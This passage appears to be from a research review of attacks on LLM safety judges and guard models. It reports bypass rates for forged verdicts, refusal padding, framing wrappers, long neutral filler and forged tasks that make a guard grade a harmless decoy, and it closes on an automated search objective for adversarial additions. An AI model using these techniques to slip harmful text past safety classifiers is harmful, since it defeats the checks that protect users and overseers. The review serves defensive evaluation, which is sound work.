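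These figures don't transfer directly to text screening, because the authority's message replaced a message from another reviewer, and the panel was meant to consider reviewers' messages. Someone who controls only the screened text would have to make part of it look like such a message. The danger is greater when one judge sees another's comments, especially if those comments quote the screened text.

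### Forged verdicts

Kanwat tried four forgeries on 200 harmful texts that Shieldstral had flagged: a plain statement that the text had been assessed as "safe", a structured moderation record, an approval note from a safety team, and a fake earlier output from the guard itself. With these forgeries, Shieldstral cleared between 6% and 19% of the texts. That was more than with the bare order in the earlier test, but far less than the 96% it cleared with a forged task on the same texts. Kanwat gives only the range for the four forgeries, and the approval note is partly an authority claim, so we can't tell whether the verdict or the supposed authority behind it mattered more.

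The phishing experiment by Li and colleagues separates these better. On the 62 phishing emails that Jev flagged without an attack, they found:

| What the forged fields said | Share of flagged emails that Jev cleared |
|---|---|
| An administrator approved it, or a system message vouched for it | 3–5% |
| A spam check found it legitimate | 10% |
| The threat level was "none" | 13% |
| Several safety checks had passed | 19% |
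| An earlier moderation service had labelled it safe | 24% |
| Both the passed checks and the moderation result | 29% |

The difference between claims of authority and forged verdicts is fairly clear, but the ranking among the forged verdicts is not. The test used only 62 emails, and the confidence intervals for the last two rows are 15–35% and 18–40%, so combining the forgeries may not have helped. On Jev, a forged verdict also had to be easy to find, and it worked only 3–5% of the time when Li and colleagues buried it inside nested fields. GPT-6 Astra's bypass rate instead rose from 14% to 20% as the nesting got deeper.

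As the previous section described, forgeries of these kinds got no harmful chat requests past Jev. A fake system message instead raised Jev's estimated probability of a jailbreak by 0.15, and a duplicated data field raised it by 0.10. Even the best forgery on GPT-6 Astra did little better than that judge's noise floor.

To explain why the same kind of lie works on an email but fails on a chat request, Li and colleagues point out that a harmful request usually matches a listed hazard, whereas a judge of phishing has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. The forged verdict can then act as one more piece of evidence. Suppose a judge reads an email and puts the odds of phishing at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the judge treats a "legitimate" label as four times likelier on a real email than on a phishing one, the odds fall to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A judge with a threshold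 of 50% would then clear the email. If the odds had started at 99 to 1, the same label would have left the probability at 96%.

The pattern can hold even if language models don't make this calculation. Of the 79 harmful chat requests that Jev flagged, only five were within 0.2 of its blocking threshold on the scale that Li and colleagues used, so a misleading label would have had to shift most of the scores a lot to change the verdict. The phishing emails were probably closer to the threshold, since Jev missed 38 of the 100 even without an attack.

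The scoring rules may also explain part of the contrast. An attacker had to get the probability of every listed hazard below 35% to clear a chat request, but only had to get a single probability below 50% to clear an email. A forgery that influenced the judge equally in both cases could therefore fail with the chat request and succeed with the email.

If this account is right, the judge treats the forged verdict as evidence rather than as a command. Li and colleagues cite a related result from another test of Jev, in which an unverified opinion containing no command changed 12.1% of its decisions. Training a judge to ignore commands might therefore do little against forged verdicts. The developer would also have to tell the judge which earlier results are genuine, and pass those results through a field that the attacker can't write to.

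### Why orders work on some judges and rarely on others

Classification training may help guard models resist orders, because it teaches them to produce a verdict about a text rather than carry out requests in it. But it did not fully protect ShieldGemma, and simple orders also rarely worked on the chat models in Li and colleagues' moderation test, even though those models had no such specialized training. The contrast between guard models and chat models depends heavily on comparing studies of safety with studies of quality.

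Size explains even less of that contrast. The Qwen3Guard model that Kanwat tested has 0.6 billion parameters, and the order cleared 0.7% of what the model had flagged. Maloyan and Namiot's order succeeded about 30% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are much larger. Size may matter more within a family, since the appeal to a supposed senior authority worked much less often on Qwen2.5-32B than on Qwen2.5-7B. But the two Gemma 3 judges differed by only 9 points on bare orders, with a margin of error of about 7 points on each.

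The answer format matters partly because it affects what counts as a success. An order that raises an essay's score from 6 to 8 out of 10 succeeds by Maloyan and Namiot's definition, while the same influence on a safety judge might leave the verdict at "unsafe". When Maloyan and Namiot counted only changed verdicts, the success rate of bare orders ranged from 16.9% (Claude 3 Opus) to 43.2% (Llama 3.2 3B). These rates are closer to those for safety judges but still higher. The ability to write free text seems to make little difference, since Kanwat's standard order had similarly small effects on Shieldstral, which returns only a score, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning.

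There is better evidence that the task affects how often orders succeed. In Maloyan and Namiot's study, bare orders succeeded 63.4% of the time when judges predicted human preferences and 38.9% when they reviewed code. As with phishing and chat requests, the judges were easier to sway where the text gave them less firm grounds for a verdict. The wording of the task can matter too. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the grading prompt on GPT-4o-mini, the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that a token refusal reversed fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. A token refusal isn't an order, but the result shows how much two judges built on the same model can differ.

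Models can follow an injected order even when the task is easy. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, gave models PDF files with trivial arithmetic questions and a line telling them what to answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 said that 1 + 2 = 3 was false when a visible line told them to. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, got it right. Guo and colleagues report only one answer per condition, so their results don't show how often each model follows the order. The order and the question also came in the same file, so the models had no obvious reason to trust one over the other. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly once the user told them to ignore misleading instructions in the file.

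The age of the models therefore remains a serious alternative explanation to the task. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations older than the chat models that Li and colleagues tested, and developers have since trained models to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Separating these explanations would require giving the same order to a guard model and the chat model it was built from, on both safety and quality tasks, with filler of the same length as a control.

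## Experiments with framing and padding that give no order

A judge can reach the wrong verdict on a response because of the words around the harmful part, even if it ignores every order in the text it screens. Researchers have tested this by leaving harmful responses unchanged and adding refusals, disclaimers, stated purposes or filler, none of which contains an order to the judge.

### Refusals as padding

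Eiras and colleagues tested four guard models on 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests and model responses with human labels. Half of the 100 were unsafe, so each missed response adds 0.02 to the false negative rate. They compared an order with padding. The order, placed after the response, stated that the response was always safe and told the judge how to answer. The padding was several hundred words of refusal, with an apology followed by general remarks on why some topics need limits. It came either after the response alone or after it with a shorter refusal in front as well. The false negative rates were:

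| Guard model | Nothing added | Order after | Refusal after | Refusal before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

The order raised the number of misses by at most one response on any guard. With padding, WildGuard went from the best score, one missed unsafe response out of 50, to missing all 50. It also stopped flagging safe responses, so it called every response safe.

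For the other three guards, more harmless text didn't always mean more misses. ShieldGemma missed 14 responses instead of 25 when a refusal followed the response. The last two columns differ only in the refusal placed before the response. Adding it made ShieldGemma miss 31 more responses and Llama Guard 3 miss 10 more, while the HarmBench classifier missed 6 fewer. But that classifier was vulnerable to length. Its false negative rate reached 0.94 when Eiras and colleagues expanded the refusal after the response to at least 8,000 characters.

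The padding described as benign is a refusal, which is what a safe response to a harmful request usually looks like. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of extra length with the effect of refusing.

The order did work on Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model that Atla trained to evaluate text in general. Its false negative rate rose from 0.06 to 0.90 and its false positive rate from 0.16 to 0.90, so it misjudged 90 of the 100 responses. Simply following the order can't explain this, because that would have produced the same verdict for every response. The order treated "yes" and "safe" as equivalent answers, but "yes" meant harmful in Selene Mini's own prompt. The judge may therefore still have been distinguishing harmful responses from harmless ones, but with the labels swapped. Long refusals affected it less than the order did, raising its false negative rate to 0.34 when placed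 after the response and 0.42 when placed on both sides.

### Short wrappers around unchanged responses

That study used long padding and a small sample. Zhou and colleagues added wrappers of at most a few sentences to 600 JailbreakBench responses, 300 harmful and 300 refusals. Six wrappers were meant to make a harmful response sound safe, and three to make a refusal sound dangerous. A program checked that the response inside each wrapper was byte-for-byte identical to the original.

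They tested eight judges: a keyword filter, GPT-4o-mini with two different grading prompts, three other chat models and two guard models. To measure the noise floor, they scored each unwrapped response three times and counted how often the verdicts differed. They couldn't do this for Llama Guard 4, so they measured its noise floor by repeatedly scoring wrapped responses. The table shows the percentage of correct "unsafe" verdicts that the six wrappers for harmful responses flipped on five of the judges.

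| What the wrapper adds | GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token refusal, then a hypothetical frame | 19.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| A claim that the text is for a university course | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| A reflection on ethics | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| A disclaimer | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
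| An imitation of careful reasoning | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| A moralizing close | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Noise floor* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Most of these figures are close to zero, and the large ones occur with different judges. The refusal flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts but barely affected Claude Haiku 4.5. The course claim flipped 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct verdicts but only 1% of GPT-4o-mini's. An attacker who doesn't know which judge a system uses would therefore have to guess which wrapper to send. DeepSeek's chat model had a noise floor of 4.8%, above all its flip rates, so its results show no effect either way.

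None of the nine wrappers had an effect on gpt-oss-safeguard above its noise floor. But Kanwat got harmful text past the same guard with forged tasks, so this resistance is specific to wrappers.

Refusals also had the strongest effect in some related studies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured much higher flip rates from a refusal in front of harmful text, 39–88% on three small chat-model judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 chat models which of two responses was safer when the only difference was an apology at the start of one, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology almost every time. When the two responses came from different models, adding an apology to one shifted win rates by at most 15 percentage points. The apology evidently mattered most when the responses were otherwise identical.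 Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges have learned to associate apologies with safety because chat models often apologize when they refuse. However, Cohere's Command R preferred the version without the apology.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' wrappers backfired. A disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag ten harmful responses that it had previously missed, and no verdict moved the other way. A moralizing close did the same for 16 responses on Llama Guard 4. This makes some sense, because a warning that the information is dangerous gives the judge evidence that it is.

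Two people checked a sample of 145 responses that included 100 flips. They confirmed 90 of the flips as errors by the judge. The other ten were all supposed refusals that contained usable harmful content, so all 44 sampled flips from "unsafe" to "safe" were errors. One annotator was an author of the study, and the other saw only 40 items.

### The grading prompt

GPT-4o-mini read the same responses in both of its columns, so the grading prompt must have caused the fall from 19.9% to 1.7% mentioned in the previous section.

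The first prompt already instructed the judge to grade content and not tone. It also described this case, saying that a response that starts by refusing and then supplies the harmful detail is still unsafe. The second, shorter prompt told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to decide only whether specific, convincing and actionable harmful content was present.

Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the prompts one element at a time, so we don't know which change made the difference. Both prompts had the judge report whether the response refused before reporting whether it was unsafe, so the order of the answers can't explain the gap. The first prompt contained more about refusals, including two statements that a response that only refuses is not unsafe. A judge that detects the refusal at the start may give those statements too much weight and overlook the warning.

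The result matters for developers who use a chat model as a judge, since rewriting a prompt takes little effort. But Zhou and colleagues didn't design the wrappers to defeat the second prompt, and an attacker who knew its wording might find one that works. Wrappers may also cause slightly more false alarms with the second prompt. The three that make refusals sound dangerous flipped 1.1–2.3% of correct "safe" verdicts with that prompt, compared with 0.4–1.9% with the first.

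### Why repeated votes barely helped

Another cheap remedy is to run the judge three times and take the majority verdict. This works well against random errors. Suppose a judge has the same probability p of clearing any harmful response, independently each time it reads one. The majority of three runs then clears it with probability

3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.199, this is about 10%, half the original rate, and fewer than 1% of responses would pass all three runs.

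The majority vote only reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 19.9% to 18.2%, and 14.4% of responses flipped on all three runs. The probability of a flip clearly varies between responses. It must be close to 1 for most of the responses that flipped, and a vote repeats the error in those cases. The wrapper also added some randomness. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 10% of responses with the token refusal, compared with 0.5% of unwrapped ones, which suggests that the refusal left some responses close to the border between the two verdicts.

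Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent. With the course claim added, 11.9% of its correct verdicts flipped on all three runs, almost the same as the 12.3% that flipped on a single run.

### Is a false claim a matter of style?

Zhou and colleagues titled their paper *Style Over Substance*, but the two wrappers with the largest effects change more than the tone. One adds the claim that the writer won't help, and the other adds the claim that the text belongs to an accredited course. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report separate figures for wrappers that add a contestable claim and those that add only commentary. Commentary flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Llama Guard 4, while claims flipped 6.2% and 5.3%.

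The evidence that style alone has an effect is fairly weak. The most successful piece of commentary, the reflection on ethics, changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" but also changed 5 from "safe" to "unsafe". That difference isn't statistically significant once Zhou and colleagues correct for testing nine wrappers.

A defender of the judges could go further and argue that context is sometimes relevant to harm. A false news story means something different when a label presents it to students as an example of propaganda, whereas malware works the same way whatever text surrounds it. The results on GPT-4o-mini give this argument some support, since the token refusal with its hypothetical frame flipped 13 of 28 correct verdicts on disinformation and none of 17 on malware.

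"Style" is a poor name for the largest effects, but the flips are still errors. The judge's task was to decide whether the response contained usable harmful content, and the response did. The judge also couldn't check the claim about the course, and a reader could delete that sentence and keep everything else. *Style Over Substance* can't show which words caused the flips, because the refusal came with a hypothetical frame and the course claim also mentioned an authorized security exercise.

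*JevAdvBench* (2026) tested attacks on Jev and found that a flawed argument containing no instruction was almost as effective as a direct command. The benchmark covers many kinds of decision besides safety, so this result may not hold for screening harmful text.

When the judge is screening a request instead of a finished response, framing can change what the right verdict is. Li and colleagues put a sentence in front of harmful requests that asked only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing, for a slide in a safety course. GPT-6 Astra cleared 56% of the requests it had flagged, and Jev cleared 9%. Li and colleagues then tested the two parts of the sentence separately:

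| What the added sentence contained | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teaching purpose only | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| The request for a general explanation only | 56% | 53% | 0% |
| Both | 56% | 26% | 9% |

On GPT-6 Astra, the changed request accounts for the whole effect. The stated purpose didn't help the attacker, and on GLM-5.3 it halved the bypass rate, possibly because calling something safety training marks the topic as dangerous. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the stated purpose, because the purpose-only sentence also asked for full detail to be kept.

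Whether a judge was right to clear such a message depends on what the generator writes next, which Li and colleagues didn't measure. This doubt doesn't arise with a wrapper around a finished response, because the harmful content already exists.

### Neutral filler

Text unrelated to safety can also hide harm from a judge. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful and harmless texts inside Wikipedia passages, after removing any passage that a guard model flagged. As the total length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of harmful texts flagged by the guard models they tested fell from 76% to 25%, while the share of harmless texts judged correctly hardly changed. Conversations, computer code and Chinese text also worked as filler, with losses of 33 to 41 points on the six guard models tested.

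To test whether length itself caused the drop in detection, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss in the main experiment therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of the input that is harmful. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reached a similar result with language models asked to pick out harmful sentences. When the number of harmful sentences was fixed, the models found fewer of them as harmless sentences were added.

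Attention offers a partial explanation. A model's attention weights at any position add up to 1, so filler competes with the harmful passage for a fixed total. If the harmful passage has k tokens, each with w times the weight of a filler token, and there are m filler tokens, its share of the attention is

kw / (kw + m)

With k = 100 and w = 5, the share is 83% with 100 filler tokens and under 5% with 10,000. In six real guards, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest inputs. Chen and colleagues also artificially increased this attention in the parts of each model that responded most to harmful passages. This raised detection by up to 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen parts had no effect. So diluted attention causes some misses, but this repair recovered only a small part of the loss.

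Among the guards, gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell least, from 84% to 69%, and WildGuard's fell most, from 86% to 0.1%. WildGuard might do better in use than its score suggests. At the longest length, 40% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong, but a system that blocks whenever it can't read the verdict would have stopped those texts.

These results also help explain the effect of the padding that Eiras and colleagues used. WildGuard still caught 76% of harmful texts at a total length of 1,024 words, mostly Wikipedia, but it missed all of theirs when they added a refusal of a few hundred words. The two studies used different texts, but a gap this large suggests that the refusal affected WildGuard far more than the extra length did. WildGuard was also trained to detect refusals, which may be why a long one outweighed the rest of the text.

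Li and colleagues found almost no effect of filler on newer judges. When they surrounded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, Jev and five chat models cleared at most 5% of the requests they had previously flagged. The researchers call this result inconclusive because few of the requests were near Jev's blocking threshold. They tried to add borderline requests, but Jev was even more confident about those.

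### Injection or ordinary error

Neutral filler isn't injection in the sense used so far. A judge that overlooks a harmful paragraph among twenty pages of history is still performing its assigned task, but badly. Kanwat similarly distinguishes forged tasks from evasion that hides harmful content from a classifier.

It is harder to tell why refusals mislead a judge. The judge might grade only the refusal, as if it were the whole response, which would be confusion about its task. Or it might read everything and count the refusal as evidence of safety, which would be a misjudgment. A judge that graded only the refusal should clear nearly every response, whatever its topic. WildGuard cleared all 50, which fits that explanation. GPT-4o-mini cleared almost half of the disinformation but none of the malware, as one would expect if it was weighing the refusal against the rest of the response.

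An attacker gains the same thing whether or not the injected text gives an order, but the remedies differ. Training a judge to disregard commands should do little against a refusal or a long history lesson, just as it should do little against forged verdicts.

These misjudgments don't require an attacker. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as stories while keeping the information. A human annotator labelled the stories afresh and agreed with every original label. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 0.04 to 0.02. Chatbots write stories, disclaimers and long answers every day, so a false negative rate measured on short, plain responses may underestimate the rate in actual use.

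## Experiments with text that imitates the judge's own prompt

Kanwat studied forged tasks, which give the judge a second question and a decoy to assess. Orders, forged verdicts and misleading refusals leave the judge with only one question and one text. Kanwat calls the effect of forged tasks target rebinding, because the judge keeps its standards but applies them to a different target.

### How a forged task works

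Most of these experiments used Shieldstral. According to Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, a fixed system message tells Shieldstral to answer only yes or no. The user message has three labelled fields: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a question about the content, and the document to assess. The labels are ordinary text, and the developer's code pastes the document after the last label.

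In the attack, the screened text begins with a harmful request, followed by an imitation question field with a safety question and an imitation document field with the decoy. The guard's prompt then contains two questions and two documents, and nothing marks the first pair as the developer's. Kanwat hypothesizes that the guard grades the last complete pair. It judges the decoy harmless and answers "no", and the software forwards the whole text, including the unchanged harmful request.

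This can work even if the guard doesn't follow an instruction or accept a claim. The forged fields that Li and colleagues gave Jev contained a verdict or a claim of authority, but none contained a new text to grade.

An earlier paper, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), also tested forging a second task. It defined prompt injection as making an application carry out the attacker's task instead of its own, and noted that the two tasks can be of the same type. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a message was hateful. The researchers followed a hateful message with a fake answer, an order to ignore previous instructions, and a second hate-detection task with a harmless message. GPT-4 gave the answer that was correct for the harmless message 72% of the time, even though its real instruction was in the system role. Software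 that checks only the form of the answer wouldn't detect the attack, because "not hateful" is a valid answer to both tasks.

That result doesn't isolate the effect of the forged task, because the attack also contained an order. GPT-4 was also only 79% accurate on hate detection without an attack, so it may have missed some of the hateful messages anyway. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, used the same combination against judges that rate the quality of translations, code and other answers. It was the strongest of the 15 attacks they tried, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the forged task either.

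### Taking the forged task apart

Kanwat tested the parts separately, with predictions and a protocol fixed before the main run. The texts were 100 short English requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Shieldstral gave 75 of them a score above 0.9, and Kanwat added different material to each of those 75:

| What the attacker added | Share of the 75 requests cleared |
|---|---|
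| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| A forged instruction | 0% |
| A forged instruction and question | 0% |
| A forged document (the decoy) | 9% |
| A forged question and document | 100% |
| A forged instruction, question and document | 92% |
| A forged question and document, placed before the request | 15% |

When the forged question and document came after the request, the median score fell from 0.986 to 0.016. The highest of the 75 scores was 0.469, below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would still have let 84% of the requests through.

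Adding filler text at the end isn't enough, and neither is adding a labelled harmless document on its own. The decoy needs a question in front of it. The forged instruction, an order to disregard the text above, made the attack slightly less effective, which is hard to explain if the guard was being persuaded.

The 15% in the last row also fits the hypothesis. When the forged pair comes first, the request directly follows the decoy and looks like part of the forged document. A guard that grades the last document would then read the request too, and should usually flag it.

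An attacker doesn't need to copy the developer's prompt exactly. Attacks using any of seven label styles worked 83–100% of the time, while the same words without labels never worked. Paraphrases of the developer's question worked every time and a generic safety question worked 89% of the time, so keeping the question secret gives little protection. An unrelated question worked only 9% of the time. The success rate ranged only from 87% to 100% across eight developer policies, although Kanwat had predicted that it would depend heavily on the policy.

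Training may help explain this tolerance. Mistral's developers randomly varied the wording of instructions and questions, and the markers that separate a prompt from a response inside the document. The *Shieldstral* report says they did this so that the guard could cope with whatever wording its users choose. The same training may also make the guard accept an attacker's imitation in many styles, though testing this would require training a guard without the variation. The training categories also included prompt injection, but a guard that has learned to recognize injections when asked about them won't necessarily resist one when the developer asks about something else.

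### Does the guard grade the decoy?

If the guard grades the decoy, a harmful decoy should make the attack fail. Kanwat tested this on 39 requests, changing only the decoy. A harmless decoy got all 39 requests past Shieldstral, and a decoy that the guard flagged when judging it alone got none past.

A larger test used 150 requests and 40 decoys. Decoys that scored below 0.1 on their own got 98% of requests past the judge, and those that scored above 0.9 got none past it. The rank correlation between a decoy's own score and its bypass rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean the bypass rate always fell as the score rose. This met Kanwat's prediction of −0.8 or stronger, but the 95% interval runs from −0.93 to −0.67, and a separate set of texts gave −0.78. Kanwat had planned the same test on Qwen3Guard but didn't run it.

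The decoy's effect counts against the idea that forged labels simply confuse the guard, since the labels were the same in every case. But the guard doesn't switch cleanly from one text to the other. One decoy scored only 0.03 on its own, yet it cleared just 33% of the 39 requests and left a median score of 0.71. The scores are easier to compare as log-odds:

ln(s / (1 − s))

The decoy's score becomes −3.5, the attacked score 0.9 and the earlier median for an unaltered request 4.3. The attacked score is about midway between the scores of the two texts, as if the guard still gave the request roughly half the weight. Bypass also did not fall steadily across the 40 decoys, because the request's score still partly affected the result when the decoy's score was middling. A guard that blended the two texts, and gave the decoy more weight when labels were forged, would produce much the same pattern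 as one that graded only the decoy.

Kanwat had labeled the 0.03 decoy "harmful" in the protocol before anyone measured its score. The planned test of a harmful decoy was therefore invalid, and Kanwat added the comparison of three decoys later.

Another follow-up tested whether the guard simply answers whatever question comes last. Kanwat forged irrelevant questions, such as whether the text was a poem, and used the harmful request as the forged document. A guard that answered the forged question would say "no", which the software would read as safe. Shieldstral cleared only 0–9% of these texts, so it doesn't simply answer the last question. It seems to keep its usual safety question and apply it to the forged document.

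Kanwat also looked for the mechanism inside the model by running each attack twice, swapping the request and decoy in the second run, and copying internal states from one run to the other. Copying the state at the final position, from layer 20 of 26 onward, flipped at least 99% of verdicts, but almost any explanation would predict that result because the guard forms its answer there. The test on the forged labels, described earlier, was no more informative. Copying the states at the request or the decoy would have been a more direct test, but Kanwat didn't do this. The case for rebinding therefore depends on how verdicts change with the input.

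### Five guards

Kanwat then built a benchmark, GuardRebind, to test forged tasks on five guard models. It has 52 attack families. Each family has a fixed structure, such as a label style and position, but in most families the decoys and questions vary. The harmful texts came from six public collections. Kanwat tested four of the guards on 600 texts each, and gpt-oss-safeguard on 200 because each query cost money.

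One kind of forgery imitated the guard's own complete grading task. Kanwat chose it before running any guard on the test texts, though the version for Qwen3Guard was revised using separate training texts. The table shows the bypass rates for the best family and for this forgery:

| Guard model | Harmful texts flagged without an attack | Best of 52 families | Forgery chosen in advance | Families above 50% |
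|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 99.2% | 71.7% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 100% | 100% | 44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 100% | 73.6% | 25 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 93.4% | 81.7% | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 100% | 71.7% | 16 |

The best-family figures are optimistic for the attacker because Kanwat picked the winner using the same texts that supplied its score. On the 300 texts used with Shieldstral, the best family cleared 99.2%, compared with 70.9% for an ordinary forged question and document. Luck accounts for little of that gap, since random error with 300 texts is only a few percentage points. The larger problem is that an attacker has to know in advance which family will win. But all five guards have freely available weights, so a patient attacker could run a copy and try many forgeries before attacking the real system.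 The best-family figure is a reasonable estimate for that attacker. For someone who knows only the guard's format, the figure for the ordinary forgery, which was chosen in advance, is a better estimate.

The earlier 100% success rate against Shieldstral came from a single collection of blunt requests, with one fixed decoy and question. With the benchmark's more varied texts, decoys and questions, the success rate of the same kind of attack fell to about 71%.

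ShieldGemma flagged so few texts without an attack that a 100% bypass rate adds only 168 misses. The best attack on Qwen3Guard has a lower bypass rate but adds about 500. If the attacks don't cause a guard to flag any text it had missed, the overall miss rate rises from 72% to 100% on ShieldGemma and from 11% to 94% on Qwen3Guard.

Shieldstral's miss rate of 50% is also surprisingly high. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 81–99% on five of the six collections that Kanwat used. A guard with 50% recall can't have an F1 score above 67%. Differences in the policy or the selection of texts may explain the gap. A guard that caught more of these texts might have a different bypass rate, because the additional texts it flagged could be easier or harder to disguise.

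### Where rebinding fits less well

A high bypass rate doesn't show that a guard was grading the decoy. ShieldGemma is the clearest example because harmful and harmless decoys worked about equally well on it.

Llama Guard 3 did respond to the decoy's content. With a harmful decoy, the strongest forgery cleared only 11.1% of the texts the guard had flagged. But the harmless filler described earlier often worked too, and a forged document without a question cleared 53–69%. So part of the effect comes from a general tendency to give more weight to whatever comes last, which would also make harmful decoys fail. The guard's template may encourage this because it limits the assessment to the user's last turn. If an attacker makes the decoy look like a new turn, a guard that follows the template closely will assess the decoy instead of the text it was meant to screen.

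Qwen3Guard was harder to fool with simple imitations. In a small test on 40 flagged texts, adding a forged conversation got 5 past the guard, while forging the entire task, including the policy and the list of harm categories, got all 40 past it. When the same long forgery contained a harmful decoy, the texts stayed flagged. Filler of the same length rarely worked on this guard, so length doesn't explain the forgery's success.

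To explain these differences, Kanwat suggests that each guard grades the latest complete task in its input, and that the guard's format determines what counts as complete. This explanation fits Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral, but it is hard to disprove if we learn what "complete" means only by seeing which forgeries work. A stronger test would be to predict which parts a forgery needs to work on a new guard before trying any attack on it.

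Four of the five guards have 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Larger guards would not necessarily be more resistant, though. Across ten chat models from 2023, Liu and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable to their combined attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success. They suspected this was because larger models were better at following instructions, including injected ones.

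### Why a separate system role did not protect the guard

gpt-oss-safeguard ought to be a difficult target because its policy is in the system role. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to put system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. The training had mixed results. On a test in which a user message tries to make the model output a forbidden phrase, the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.512, where higher is better. The model it was built from scored 0.639. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so it doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks while classifying text.

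Kanwat first tried 30 AdvBench requests that the guard flagged. A forgery of the guard's own format got all 30 through. A version without a command got 93% through when the decoy was harmless and none when it was harmful. In the larger benchmark, the forgery chosen in advance, also without a command, got 71.7% of 113 flagged texts through. The best family got all of them through, but it included a command to disregard the text above, so its success could reflect either rebinding or obedience.

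The system role prevents the attacker from editing the policy, but the attack works without doing so. The forgery sits inside the user message and imitates the start of new developer and user messages, and the guard appears to apply the genuine policy to the harmless text in the last forged message. To stop this, the guard would also have to assess the whole of the real user message as a single text, including any parts that look like new messages.

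Imitating this particular format mattered. Generic labels worked well on Shieldstral but cleared only 2–13% on gpt-oss-safeguard. *ChatInject* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents. A persuasive fake conversation hijacked them 13.8% of the time on average, but 45.6% when the attacker wrote it in the target model's own chat format. The gain was small for Grok-2, whose format has only weak markers between roles. Both results fit the role confusion account, in which text gains authority by resembling a trusted source. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) adds that models trained to keep roles apart can learn shortcuts based on position, such as giving special authority to text near the start.

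A software fault may also help explain the results. Kanwat tested Llama Guard 4, which has a fixed list of harm categories and takes no policy from the developer, and all 29 requests it had flagged got through. But Kanwat ran it through an outside service and couldn't rule out that the forged markers had broken the service's formatting software. gpt-oss-safeguard ran through the same service, so a similar fault might have contributed there. The harmful decoy's effect shows that the guard read the decoy, but not whether the model or the software caused the confusion.

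The developer's code for reading verdicts can make the attack easier. When a text contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned a separate verdict for each one. Kanwat counted the text as flagged if any verdict was "unsafe". Counting only the last verdict would have raised the bypass rates of two attack families from about 3% to about 90%.

### What happens after the guard is fooled

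All these rates measure only the guard's verdict. The generator would receive the forged task along with the harmful request, and it might refuse the request or respond to the decoy instead. Kanwat therefore treats the bypass rates as an upper limit on the harm that would reach a user. The experiments didn't place forged tasks in retrieved documents, tool results or multi-turn conversations.

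## Experiments with text found by automated search

People wrote the attacks described so far by guessing what might sway a judge. A program can instead search for text that has this effect. Because the program selects only for the effect on the verdict, the text it finds may be an instruction, a few formatting symbols or nonsense.

### What the search maximizes

Suppose an attacker has n harmful texts, x₁ to xₙ, and wants a single addition a that gets all of them past the judge. The program looks for the a that maximizes

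(1/n) Σ P(safe | T(p, xᵢ + a)) − λC(a)

P is the probability that the judge outputs "safe" given the template T filled with the policy and the altered text. Averaging over many texts favors additions that the attacker can reuse. With n = 1, the program tailors the addition to one text. C(a) penalizes unnatural wording, and λ sets the weight of this penalty, which many attacks omit.

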